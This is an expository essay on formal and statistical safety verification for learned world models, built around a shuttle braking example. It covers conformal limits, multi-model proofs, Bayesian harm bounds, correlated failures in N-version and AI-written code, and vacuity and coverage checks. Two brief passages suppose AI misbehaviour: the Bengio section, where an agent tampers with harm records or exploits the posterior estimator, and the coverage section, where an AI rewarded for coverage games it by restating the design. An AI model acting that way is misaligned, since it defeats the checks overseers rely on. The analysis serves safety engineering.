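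If the new stop is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the 1,000 stops were equally likely to occur in any order, then the new error is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 errors are ranked by size. Its chance of being among the 990 smallest is therefore 990 in 1,000. A bad network has larger errors and so gets a wider limit, but the probability stays the same.

This probability is an average over all the situations in the recordings. If 1 per cent of stops are on ice, the limit could fail on every icy stop and still meet the guarantee. The chances of failure also add up over the steps of a plan. To keep the total to 1 per cent over 30 steps, engineers would need to keep the chance of failure at each step to 1 in 3,000, and they would need at least 2,999 recorded errors to calibrate the limit.

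Exchangeability is the assumption that people still have to trust, and it fails easily. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) explains that a change in conditions between calibration and use can invalidate the guarantee, and *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) makes the same point about control. The AI system can cause the change itself, since a new driving policy leads to situations that the old one never reached. *When Environments Shift* (2026) concludes that planners that predict how other agents will move cannot reuse data from the training conditions as is once those conditions change.

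Some methods for changing conditions give more weight to recordings that resemble the new situation, which requires knowing how the situation has changed. Adaptive conformal inference widens the limit after a miss and narrows it after successes. It doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee covers only the share of misses over a long run, and a single miss may destroy a shuttle before the limit can widen.

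*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines conformal limits with reachable sets. Its world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. One conformal limit bounds the error of each predicted step. Another marks out the region where most of the calibration data lie, and the planner may use only plans whose reachable sets stay inside it. This keeps the planner out of regions that the network has not learned. But a proof about the compressed numbers helps protect a pedestrian only if those numbers still encode the pedestrian's position, and people have to trust that they do.

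### From accurate predictions to safe operation

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how well research connects a model's accuracy to safety. Their survey cites 163 works and sorts results by how far the measurements went: the model's predictions, the plans based on them, the system's behaviour when it carried out a plan, or its operation over time. They conclude that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. One study in the survey found that a model's single-step accuracy need not correlate with the performance of a controller that uses it. A model that is well calibrated on average may still be poorly calibrated for the plans a planner selects.

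One suggestion is to look for decision-critical errors, which change a safety-relevant decision such as whether a plan counts as safe. An error of 0.45 m in the shuttle's predicted stopping point doesn't change the decision when the obstacle is 40 m away, but it can at 20 m. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the planner and the situation, and engineers can't determine it from the network's average score.

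In their survey, Wang and colleagues say a main limitation of the evidence is that few studies follow a model's effects all the way from prediction to consequence. OccWorld, for instance, predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Its developers tested the predictions and planned routes against recordings, which does not establish that a car following those routes would drive safely. The survey is not exhaustive and gives no accident rates. An engineer choosing a learned world model can find many figures on its prediction accuracy, but very few on how often its mistakes would hurt someone.

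## Using several models so that not all need be right

Measurements often leave several world models that fit the recordings equally well, and engineers may have no way to tell which is right. They don't have to choose, because they can prove the shuttle safe under each model separately. If M₁ ⊢ φ and M₂ ⊢ φ, then

M₁ ∨ M₂ ⊢ φ,

where ∨ means "or". With only the first proof, people have to trust that M₁ is true of the world. With both, they have to trust only that M₁ or M₂ is. (Both proofs use the same description of the system, so that stays in the trusted base.)

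Suppose the shuttle travels at 8 m/s. It still detects obstacles 20 m ahead, and its brakes still act after half a second. In model 1, the road is dry and full braking achieves at least 5 m/s², but the obstacle may move towards the shuttle at up to 4 m/s. The shuttle stops within 10.4 m and 2.1 s, and the obstacle covers at most 8.4 m in that time, for a total of 18.8 m. In model 2, the obstacle does not move, but the road may be icy, so full braking may achieve as little as 2 m/s². The shuttle then needs up to 20 m to stop. Both proofs succeed, but the second has no margin.

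Neither model covers a cyclist riding toward the shuttle on an icy road, where the shuttle would need 38 m to stop safely. A single model covering both dangers would limit the shuttle to about 4.8 m/s. Two separate proofs allow 8 m/s, but the engineer then has to trust that the two dangers never occur together.

One of the models also has to be right for the whole run. Suppose the cyclist approaches for half a second and then stops, and the road turns icy just as the brakes act. The shuttle covers 4 m before it brakes and 16 m afterwards, and the cyclist covers 2 m, so they collide. At each moment one of the two models is right, but neither is right for the whole run.

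### All models, most models, or the average

Engineers with many models may find that no useful plan is safe under all of them. They could instead accept a plan that is safe under at least k of their n models. If at least n − k + 1 of the models are right, at most k − 1 are wrong, so the plan is safe under at least one correct model and is therefore safe in reality. With three models, lowering the requirement from all three to two raises the number that engineers must trust to be right from at least one to at least two.

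If the models give probabilities, engineers can also average them. Suppose models A and B put the chance that a certain plan ends in a collision at 0.0001, and model C puts it at 1. The engineers give C a probability of 0.5 per cent and divide the rest between A and B. The average risk is

0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.0051.

If they accept any plan with a risk below 1 per cent, the three rules give these results:

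| Rule | Verdict on the plan | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under all models | Reject | That at least one model is right |
| Safe under a majority | Accept | That at least two of the three are right |
| Safe on average | Accept | The models, and the probabilities given to them |

The average hides how bad the first plan is if C is right. If all three models give a second plan a risk of 0.5 per cent, about five of every thousand shuttles that carry it out will crash. If a thousand shuttles carry out the first plan, either hardly any will crash or all of them will, even though the average risk is the same for both plans.

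Averaging still has an advantage over requiring every model's approval, which lets a single silly model, such as one in which the brakes never work, block everything. If approval must be unanimous, somebody has to decide which models should have a veto.

### Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging the members' predictions of harm can underestimate the risk if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest prediction avoids this because it is always at least as high as the correct member's. Since real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues weigh them by the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each theory given the data.

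Their simplest theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a given action, a program multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the probability of harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and observations from a moving vehicle are far from independent.

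A second theorem does without independence. Before the AI system acts, a program does the following:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the action.
4. Reject the action if that figure is above a chosen limit.

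Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that people will accept. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure in step 3 never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs.

In the proof, because the data come from the true theory, one divided by that theory's posterior probability cannot rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never reaches that level, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δp, and hence above α. The combined probability in step 2 is at most 1, so the true theory stays on the list.

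Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns. The game ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. The 1,024 candidate theories are all equally probable at the start. For a 95 per cent guarantee, α has to be below about 0.00005, so a theory with one chance in 10,000 of being true can still block an action.

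With α close to zero, the program rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it exploded often. For values in between, the results were similar to those of plain averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. These results are weak for the proposal, because the theorem gives a strong guarantee only when α is so small that the agent can do almost nothing.

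The bounds also require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a probability above zero. If it is missing, independent data will favour the candidates that predict them best. For a shuttle that has run all summer, those might be theories that fit dry roads but could be badly wrong about ice. Adding more candidates makes an omission less likely, but it also leaves less probability for each, so α must be smaller and the program becomes more cautious.

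Bengio and colleagues discuss a problem with learning about harm from records. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. If the AI system tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second. A small enough α probably keeps both on the list until the records first become inaccurate, so the program can reject the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. For realistic theories, a neural network would also have to estimate the posterior, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

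### Sets of probability distributions

Giving model C a probability of 0.5 per cent may imply more precision than anyone has. An engineer might say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 3 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of doubt, known as Knightian uncertainty, as well as ordinary probabilities. One way is to keep a set of distributions and require the plan to be acceptable under every one.

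In the example, the average risk now ranges from about 0.0011 to 0.0301. The upper figure exceeds the 1 per cent limit, so the engineers reject the plan. They only need to calculate the two ends of the range, because the average changes linearly between them.

This method gives the plain average when the set contains only one distribution over the models. When the set contains every possible distribution, a plan must pass under every model. Engineers can choose a set between these extremes, depending on how cautious they want to be. People no longer have to trust the exact figure of 0.5 per cent, but they do have to trust that the range is wide enough and that the models are not all wrong.

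A modeller can also attach a set of distributions to each step instead of to the whole run. The verifier then has to allow for a different distribution at every step, which covers a road that turns icy while a vehicle is braking. But it also has to allow for worst-case sequences that would never happen, as reachability calculations do when they treat disturbances as adversarial.

### What shared mistakes cost

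The case for several models depends on how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose that each of two models is wrong with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from a source that affects both, such as a table of friction values that both teams copied. The shared source then causes an error with probability 0.001, and the rest of the errors coincide with probability of about 0.009 × 0.009. The total is

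0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

or about eleven times the figure for independent errors. A third model that relies on the same table barely helps, since the result can never fall below 0.001. Engineers call this a common-cause error. Machines can have them too: Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

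Only some shared errors are dangerous. If one model has the shuttle braking at exactly 6 m/s² and another at exactly 2 m/s², while the real rate is 4 m/s², both models are false. But a plan that stops the shuttle in time at 2 m/s² also stops it in time at 4 m/s². A guarantee that requires a plan to be safe under both models fails only if both wrongly predict that the same plan is safe.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

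Knight and Leveson tested whether programs, rather than world models, fail independently when different people write them. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a computer uses the output that most of the programs give. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required every version to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

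The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of tests. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that if failures were independent, the expected number of tests with at least two failures would be 127. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

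Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed on 702 tests in a million and an average pair failed together on 13. If versions had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on only 0.36. A second version therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54, which is worth having but far short of the factor of 1,900 that independence would have given. Since no more than eight versions ever failed at once, a majority of the 27 would have been right on every test. But few projects could afford 27 versions, and an error shared by all 27 and the trusted program would have gone unnoticed.

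Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so the problem did not lie with just one of them. In a later study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the conditions under which people write programs would do little to reduce correlated failures.

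Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had set out a theory of such coincidences the year before. Its central idea is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

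where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programmers who never meet will still fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to world models. Ice, glare and people who behave strangely are hard for everyone to model, so two teams working separately are likely to make errors on the same journeys.

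Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when they have to be extremely reliable. By the 3/N rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

### Errors that language models share

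Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs. An engineer could then generate twenty world models in an afternoon, so whether they fail independently would matter in practice.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the same specification and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million more. At least two versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected. Most of the failing versions failed on the same two conditions, both about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, though a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

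Taking the majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far for the method. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed on 10,469 tests. About 68 per cent of all possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. This would be expected if two of the three versions usually had the same fault, because a majority vote cannot correct a fault that two versions share.

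*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study, covering 224 problems and twelve language models, none among today's strongest. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and this share fell to 24 per cent when the same language model wrote all five. Asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. Failures coincided more strongly on inputs at the edge of what a problem permits, which is a concern for safety because accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions.

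The evidence is mixed on whether better language models make shared failures less likely. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had failures less like those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, as do models from the same developer. The two studies measured different things, since the second looked at whether two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Neither tested world models. A program for a contest problem can be checked against a correct output, but an omission shared by twenty world models may stay hidden until it causes an accident.

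It seems sensible to get models from sources that differ as much as possible, such as one based on the physics of tyres and another on recorded stops, written by different people or by language models from different companies. Engineers can then look for what the models still have in common, as hardware designers look for common causes of failure. Human reviewers may also share mistakes if they learned from the same textbooks.

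### Discarding models that observation refutes

Requiring safety under every model limits what the system can do, but the limits may not last long. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes an agent that learns by trial and reward and starts with a set of models. Each model comes with a proof and runtime monitors derived from that proof. At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. It then discards every model inconsistent with what it observed.

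Suppose the shuttle starts with three models, in which full braking achieves exactly 5, 3.34 or 2 m/s². It has to stay safe even if the 2 m/s² model is right, which limits its speed to 8 m/s. If a hard stop on an empty stretch then slows it at 5 m/s², it can discard the other two models and go up to 11.8 m/s. The agent can also choose actions specifically to tell models apart, as long as those actions are safe under every remaining model.

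Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one model in the starting set is accurate. The agent's observations always fit that model, so the agent never discards it and never takes an action it forbids. They also prove that the agent will eventually discard all the wrong models, provided that in every state some safe action would show each of them to be wrong. That is a strong condition, because the only way to show that a model of ice is wrong may be to brake hard on ice, which may be unsafe.

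Engineers can build the starting set of models by applying prepared changes to a model they have already verified, such as adding a disturbance or making a fixed obstacle move. Each change also updates the controller and the proof to match the new model. This is quicker than starting again for each model, but the set will not include models that require a change nobody prepared.

In a simulation of a car following another car, an unknown factor altered the effect of the acceleration command. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model. Fulton and Platzer included the right model in the set, so the simulation tested the algorithm but not its main assumption. The factor also stayed the same throughout each run, so a discarded model was never needed again. A shuttle that discards its model of ice on a sunny stretch has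 no protection when it reaches a frozen bridge, unless it restores the full set of models whenever conditions might have changed. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set in another simulation, when a car moves from a junction to a pedestrian crossing.

The published algorithm does not handle observations that refute every model. The agent may take any action that is safe under all the remaining models, so if none remain, it may take any action at all. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the set contains an accurate model. An engineer who doubts that assumption has to add a rule that stops the shuttle when the set is empty.

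## Finding empty and incomplete specifications by vacuity and coverage checks

An agent that has discarded all its models may take any action, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. A useless specification can hold for the same reason. Suppose the specification covers only what the shuttle does after it detects an obstacle, and the modelled shuttle never detects one. No run of the model can then break the specification, so the verifier reports success.

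Programs can find many faults of this kind using only the specification, the model and a verifier that they can run many times. They don't need a separate description of what people intended.

### The shuttle's requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators about time. Two of them are enough here. G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. Write *detected* for "the obstacle signal is on" and *stopped* for "the shuttle is standing still and has hit nothing". The requirement "always, if an obstacle is detected, the shuttle stops before it" then becomes

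G(detected → F stopped),

where the arrow means "if … then". A shuttle that hits the obstacle can never count as stopped afterwards, so a run that ends in a collision breaks the formula.

A model checker is a verifier that examines every state a finite model can reach and determines whether the formula holds in every run. If the formula fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the formula. If it holds, most model checkers just report success. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that engineers should still suspect an error after a success, because the model may be wrong or the specification may leave something out.

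### A pass that proves nothing

Suppose an engineer models the shuttle's sensor and controller separately. The sensor sets a variable named *obstacle*, but the controller and the formula use one named *obstacles*, which starts false and never changes. The modelled shuttle drives into everything in its path, but the formula still holds because *obstacles* is false at every step.

This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the specification holds for a reason that makes part of it irrelevant, here the part about stopping. In the simplest form, which Beatty and Bryant called "antecedent failure" in 1994, the "if" side of a rule never comes true.

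Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM published an efficient test for vacuous passes in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi soon extended it to many more kinds of formula. It works as follows:

1. Choose a part of the formula.
2. Count the negations around it, including one for the "if" side of an arrow. The part is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd.
3. Replace a positive part with "false" or a negative part with "true".
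4. Run the model checker again. If the new formula still holds, that part did no work.

Step 3 makes the formula as hard to satisfy as possible. If *stopped* were true more often, the formula could only become easier to satisfy, so the hardest case is that *stopped* is never true. For *detected*, the hardest case is that it is always true. A formula that is still satisfied in the hardest case would be satisfied under any other replacement. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, defines a part as having no effect if anything could replace it without changing the result. For a part that occurs only once, trying "true" and "false" is enough to check this.

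The shuttle's formula has two basic parts to try:

| Part | Replacement | What the new formula requires | Model with the wrong name | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stopped* | False | No obstacle is ever detected | Holds | Fails |
| *detected* | True | From every moment on, the shuttle eventually stops | Fails | Fails |

A single "holds" in the table makes the pass vacuous. Once the engineer corrects the name, the original formula still holds but both altered formulas fail, so both parts of the original now affect the result.

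For the failure in the first row, the model checker returns a counterexample to "no obstacle is ever detected", which is a run where the shuttle does detect one. Since the original formula holds in every run, the shuttle also stops in this one. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness. It might show the shuttle travelling at 10 m/s, detecting an obstacle 20 m ahead and stopping after 15 m. If an engineer instead saw the shuttle detect an obstacle 200 m away, they would know the model was wrong.

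However, one witness is enough to pass the test. If the wrong name affected only pedestrians, the witness might show the shuttle stopping for a parked car, and the test would miss the error. Engineers can write and test a separate formula for each kind of obstacle, but only for the kinds they think of.

### One formula in five

Beer and colleagues reported that, in IBM's experience, typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, which made them at least a fifth of all passes. A vacuous pass, they added, always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. These are one company's impressions of its own chips in the 1990s, so the figure may not carry over to AI systems, but it is still a good reason to distrust a first pass.

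"Always" is probably too strong. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi write only that vacuous passes often signal a problem. Shoham Ben-David, one of the four IBM researchers, later wrote *Vacuity in practice* with Copty and other colleagues. It notes that, according to published studies, engineers do not consider every vacuous pass a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so an engineer may wait a long time for a warning that is of no interest.

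A warning can also seem harmless when the specification is wrong. Suppose that every run of the shuttle model ends safely at a terminus, where the shuttle waits for good. Then "from every moment on, the shuttle eventually stops" is true, and the test reports that *detected* doesn't affect whether the formula holds. The English requirement was that the shuttle stop before the obstacle, but any later stop satisfies the formula. It would hold even if the shuttle ignored a pedestrian who jumped out of the way, because the shuttle later stops at the terminus. An engineer might miss this and dismiss the warning, reasoning that a shuttle that always eventually stops also stops after detecting an obstacle.

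### Assumptions that contradict each other

A world model can also make a proof vacuous. If its assumptions contradict each other, no behaviour satisfies them all, so any claim about all the behaviours that satisfy them is trivially true.

Assumptions that come from different people can contradict each other. Suppose the brake manufacturer states that full braking slows the shuttle at 5 m/s² or more. A physicist adds that no braking rate can exceed μg, and a survey crew adds that μ is at most 0.4 on the route in winter. The last two assumptions limit braking to 3.92 m/s². The winter model therefore contains no run in which the shuttle brakes fully, so a verifier can prove any claim about full braking, including that it always stops the shuttle within a metre.

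The remedy is to show at least one behaviour that satisfies all the assumptions at once. A program can search for suitable values of the speed, the braking rate and μ. The behaviour must include braking, because a parked shuttle also satisfies all three assumptions. A recording of a real hard stop also works if it satisfies every assumption, so engineers who have already tested their model against measurements may need little extra work.

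Users can also ask the verifier to prove a false statement at various points in a program. If it succeeds, then either the assumptions contradict each other or no run reaches that point. Certora, which makes verification tools for blockchain programs, adds such a test to each rule. Its documentation gives the example of a rule that assumes account 0 holds no tokens. The program being checked rejects every query about account 0, so no starting state satisfies the assumption. A failed proof is weaker evidence that a point is reachable than an actual run that reaches it, because the verifier may have run out of time.

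Some contradictions appear only in particular cases. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. A programmer hasn't yet written a search function, so Dafny assumes that, given a list and two positions in it, the function will return a position strictly between the two where the wanted value is stored. The programmer then searches the list 42, 43 for the value 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the assumption cannot be true for this search. Dafny then proves that the value found is 45, which is neither in the list nor the value wanted, and by default it gives no warning.

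Finding a single behaviour that meets the assumption would not have exposed this mistake, because with a longer list and positions 0 and 5, the function could have returned position 3 and met it. Engineers therefore need such a behaviour for each situation in which the proof relies on an assumption, not just one for the whole model.

### Changing the system to test the specification

A formula can pass non-vacuously and still leave most of a system's behaviour unchecked. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, point out that a bug can escape even an exhaustive check if it violates none of the properties engineers chose to verify. Chockler and colleagues add that the designer often writes the specification, so the designer probably overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

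In ordinary testing, coverage means the share of a program that the tests have run. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that this measure is useless for model checking, because a model checker visits every reachable state anyway. Hoskote and colleagues instead measure coverage by taking a system that satisfies its specification, flipping the value of one signal in one state, and checking again. If the specification now fails, it covers that signal in that state. If it still holds, an error there would go undetected.

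Suppose a model of the shuttle has three states and three signals that the shuttle controls:

| State | *stopped* | *locked* (doors) | *lights* (brake lights) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Off | On | Off | Cruising or braking |
| Braking | Off | On | On | Halted |
| Halted | On | Off | On | Halted or cruising |

The obstacle signal is on while the shuttle is braking or halted. With three states and three signals, there are nine values to flip. Only one flip, turning *stopped* off in the halted state, makes the formula G(detected → F stopped) fail, so its coverage is 1/9, or 11 per cent.

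The eight uncovered values are more useful to an engineer than the percentage. One of them shows that the doors could be unlocked while the shuttle is cruising, and the specification would still hold. The engineers add a formula to prevent that. They then find that doors that never unlock would pass too, and add another. Finally they deal with the brake lights, which the driver behind needs to see:

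| Formula added | Meaning | Values newly covered | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(detected → F stopped) | The shuttle stops after detecting an obstacle | *stopped* when halted | 1/9 = 11% |
| G(¬stopped → locked) | The doors are locked unless the shuttle has stopped | *locked* when cruising and when braking | 3/9 = 33% |
| G(stopped → ¬locked) | The doors are unlocked whenever the shuttle has stopped | *locked* when halted; *stopped* when cruising and when braking | 6/9 = 67% |
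| G(lights ↔ detected) | The brake lights are on exactly when the obstacle signal is | *lights* in all three states | 9/9 = 100% |

Fonseca and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test by hand when they disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests and found that the system still satisfied its specification. Engineers can test other things by changing a program's outputs or the specification instead of the system.

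### What counts as a change

The percentage depends on which changes the engineers try. Chockler and colleagues leave out signals that come from the environment, since the system can't control them. Excluding the obstacle signal leaves nine values in the example instead of twelve. This makes sense for judging a specification of the shuttle, but it means 100 per cent coverage provides no evidence about the sensor, the road or anything else in the world model.

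When a signal also determines where the system goes next, as the command to brake does, the coverage check redirects the steps that lead into the altered state. A cruder check fixes a signal at one value everywhere, for example by keeping the brake lights permanently off.

Flipping a signal on every visit to a state and flipping it on only one visit are different checks, and neither finds everything the other finds. Chockler and colleagues show this with a system that has one state and one signal, like a lamp that is always lit. The formula "the lamp is lit at some time" still holds if the lamp goes dark once, but fails if it is always dark. The reverse is true of "the lamp is always lit or never lit", which holds if the lamp is always dark but fails if it goes dark once.

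Removing behaviour from a system needs a different test, because a formula that holds in every run still holds after some of the runs are deleted. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi therefore check whether the deletion makes the formula vacuous. In the shuttle model, the shuttle never detects an obstacle once the braking state is deleted. The original formula still holds, but only vacuously, which shows that the braking state matters to it. They also conclude from years of work on simulation that no single coverage measure can be absolute.

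Checking coverage can take a lot of computing. The simplest method runs the model checker once for every signal in every state, so a model with a million states and 20 signals needs 20 million runs. Hoskote and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for a restricted class of formulas, but its results depend on how a formula is worded. Chockler and colleagues object that it can count states as covered by a formula that is true of every possible system. For example, "If the brake lights are on, the brake lights are on" would cover every state where they are on, although it requires nothing. The algorithms by Chockler and colleagues save time by sharing work between the altered systems, which are mostly identical.

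Full coverage isn't always a sensible goal either. An earlier method compared the system with the most permissive system that would satisfy the specification, and treated any difference as a possible gap. Chockler and colleagues thought this too strict, because a specification should be much more abstract than the system it describes. A safety specification for the shuttle doesn't need to cover when the cabin lights come on. Low coverage may also mean that the system contains redundant parts, so someone has to decide whether each uncovered item matters.

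### Which assumptions a proof used

A program can examine one successful proof and list what it used, which avoids changing the system thousands of times. Tomb and Joshi do this for Dafny programs. The verifier labels each assumption, goal and program statement and translates them all into logic. A solver then tries to show that the goal cannot be false while everything else is true. If it succeeds, it returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a list of labels for the parts that were enough to rule out a false goal. Anything not on the list could change without affecting that proof.

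The meaning of an omission depends on what is missing:

- If the goal is missing, the solver found a contradiction without it, so the proof is vacuous. The search for 47 is such a case.
- If an assumption is missing, the proof doesn't need it.
- If a program statement is missing, either the specification places no limit on it or no run reaches it.

One of Tomb and Joshi's examples is a program that looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Dafny proves that the program never reads outside the list. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the list is sorted, so that assumption can be removed. It also doesn't use the statements that return the answer, so the program could return a wrong position every time and still pass. They report that the analysis adds only modest overhead to verifying a large collection of industrial Dafny code.

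For a safety guarantee, the most valuable part of the result may be the list of assumptions that the proof doesn't use. Suppose the shuttle's world model states a minimum braking rate, a maximum brake delay, a detection distance and a maximum weight with passengers. If the proof of the stopping distance uses only the first three, the engineers can delete the weight limit from the world model, and nobody has to trust it for this guarantee. The weight may still affect the braking rate, in which case it matters as evidence for that assumption. Unlike the vacuity and coverage tests, which only reveal faults, this test can make the trusted base smaller.

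The list of assumptions used in a proof may be longer than necessary, because solvers don't usually search for the smallest set that works. More than one set may also work. If the world model contains both a minimum braking rate and the friction assumptions that imply it, a proof may use either. Engineers who find the braking rate easier to measure can remove the friction assumptions and check that the proof still succeeds.

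### A specification that passes and is wrong

The four formulas in the shuttle example pass every test: each part of each formula affects whether that formula holds, at least one behaviour satisfies all four, and their coverage is 100 per cent. Yet they allow the shuttle to brake for an obstacle in the middle of a busy road, halt and unlock its doors. A passenger who steps out may then be hit by a passing car.

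The specification itself requires this behavior, since under its third formula the doors must unlock whenever the shuttle has stopped. The engineers added that formula after the coverage test revealed that permanently locked doors would pass. The gap was real, but the test could not show which rule should fill it, and the engineers chose one that matched what the shuttle already did.

Engineers under pressure to report high coverage may be tempted to describe the existing design in formulas, state by state. This quickly reaches full coverage, but it turns every mistake in the design into a requirement. An AI system rewarded for the coverage of the specifications it writes could learn to do the same.

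Vacuity and coverage checks do not detect a mistake that the specification and the model share. To find the fault in the door rule, someone has to picture the shuttle stopped with traffic passing it and ask whether the doors should be unlocked.

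## Running a specification on examples

A program can help people picture cases like the shuttle halted in traffic by executing a specification step by step and displaying the states it allows. Engineers call this animation. Someone who knows the subject then points out the states that should never happen.

ProB, a widely used animator, works on models made of variables and operations that change them. Each operation has a condition for when it may occur. At each step, ProB lists the operations whose conditions hold, the user picks one, and ProB computes the next state. The Alloy Analyzer instead takes logical statements and searches for an example that satisfies all of them, up to a size the user sets.

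An animation of the shuttle's four formulas would show it halted with its doors unlocked, but it wouldn't show passing cars, because the model has no variable for them. If the engineers add one, some runs will show the shuttle halted and unlocked with traffic on both sides, and a bus driver who saw this would probably object at once. An animation therefore reveals a danger only if the model contains whatever makes the state dangerous and somebody looks at the right run. With five possible operations at each step, there are almost ten million runs of ten steps.

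### Replaying the scenarios of a railway standard

In 2017 the signalling company Thales needed software for a new European train control concept called Hybrid Level 3. Railways normally treat a whole section of track as occupied if its detector registers a train. Hybrid Level 3 divides each section into shorter virtual subsections, so that trains can follow each other more closely. It uses the detectors and position reports that trains send by radio to classify each subsection as free, occupied, unknown or ambiguous. The last two states are for subsections that may contain a train that isn't reporting its position.

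Researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf worked with Thales in four steps:

1. They translated the rules for changing a subsection's status into a formal model, with one operation for each variant of a rule.
2. They added a model of the surroundings, which keeps track of where each train physically is, moves it and sends its reports.
3. They replayed the example scenarios from the standard in ProB and compared each state with the one the standard described.
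4. They investigated every difference, with railway experts inspecting the animation on a diagram of the track.

In one scenario, a subsection became "unknown" when it should have become "free" under the standard, because the rule referred to a timer for the wrong section of track. Under another rule, a section was treated as holding an unidentified train if no train had permission to be there *or* no train had reported being there. Detectors usually react before a train's next report arrives, so the system would have treated every ordinary train entering a free section as unidentified. The team concluded that "or" should be "and".

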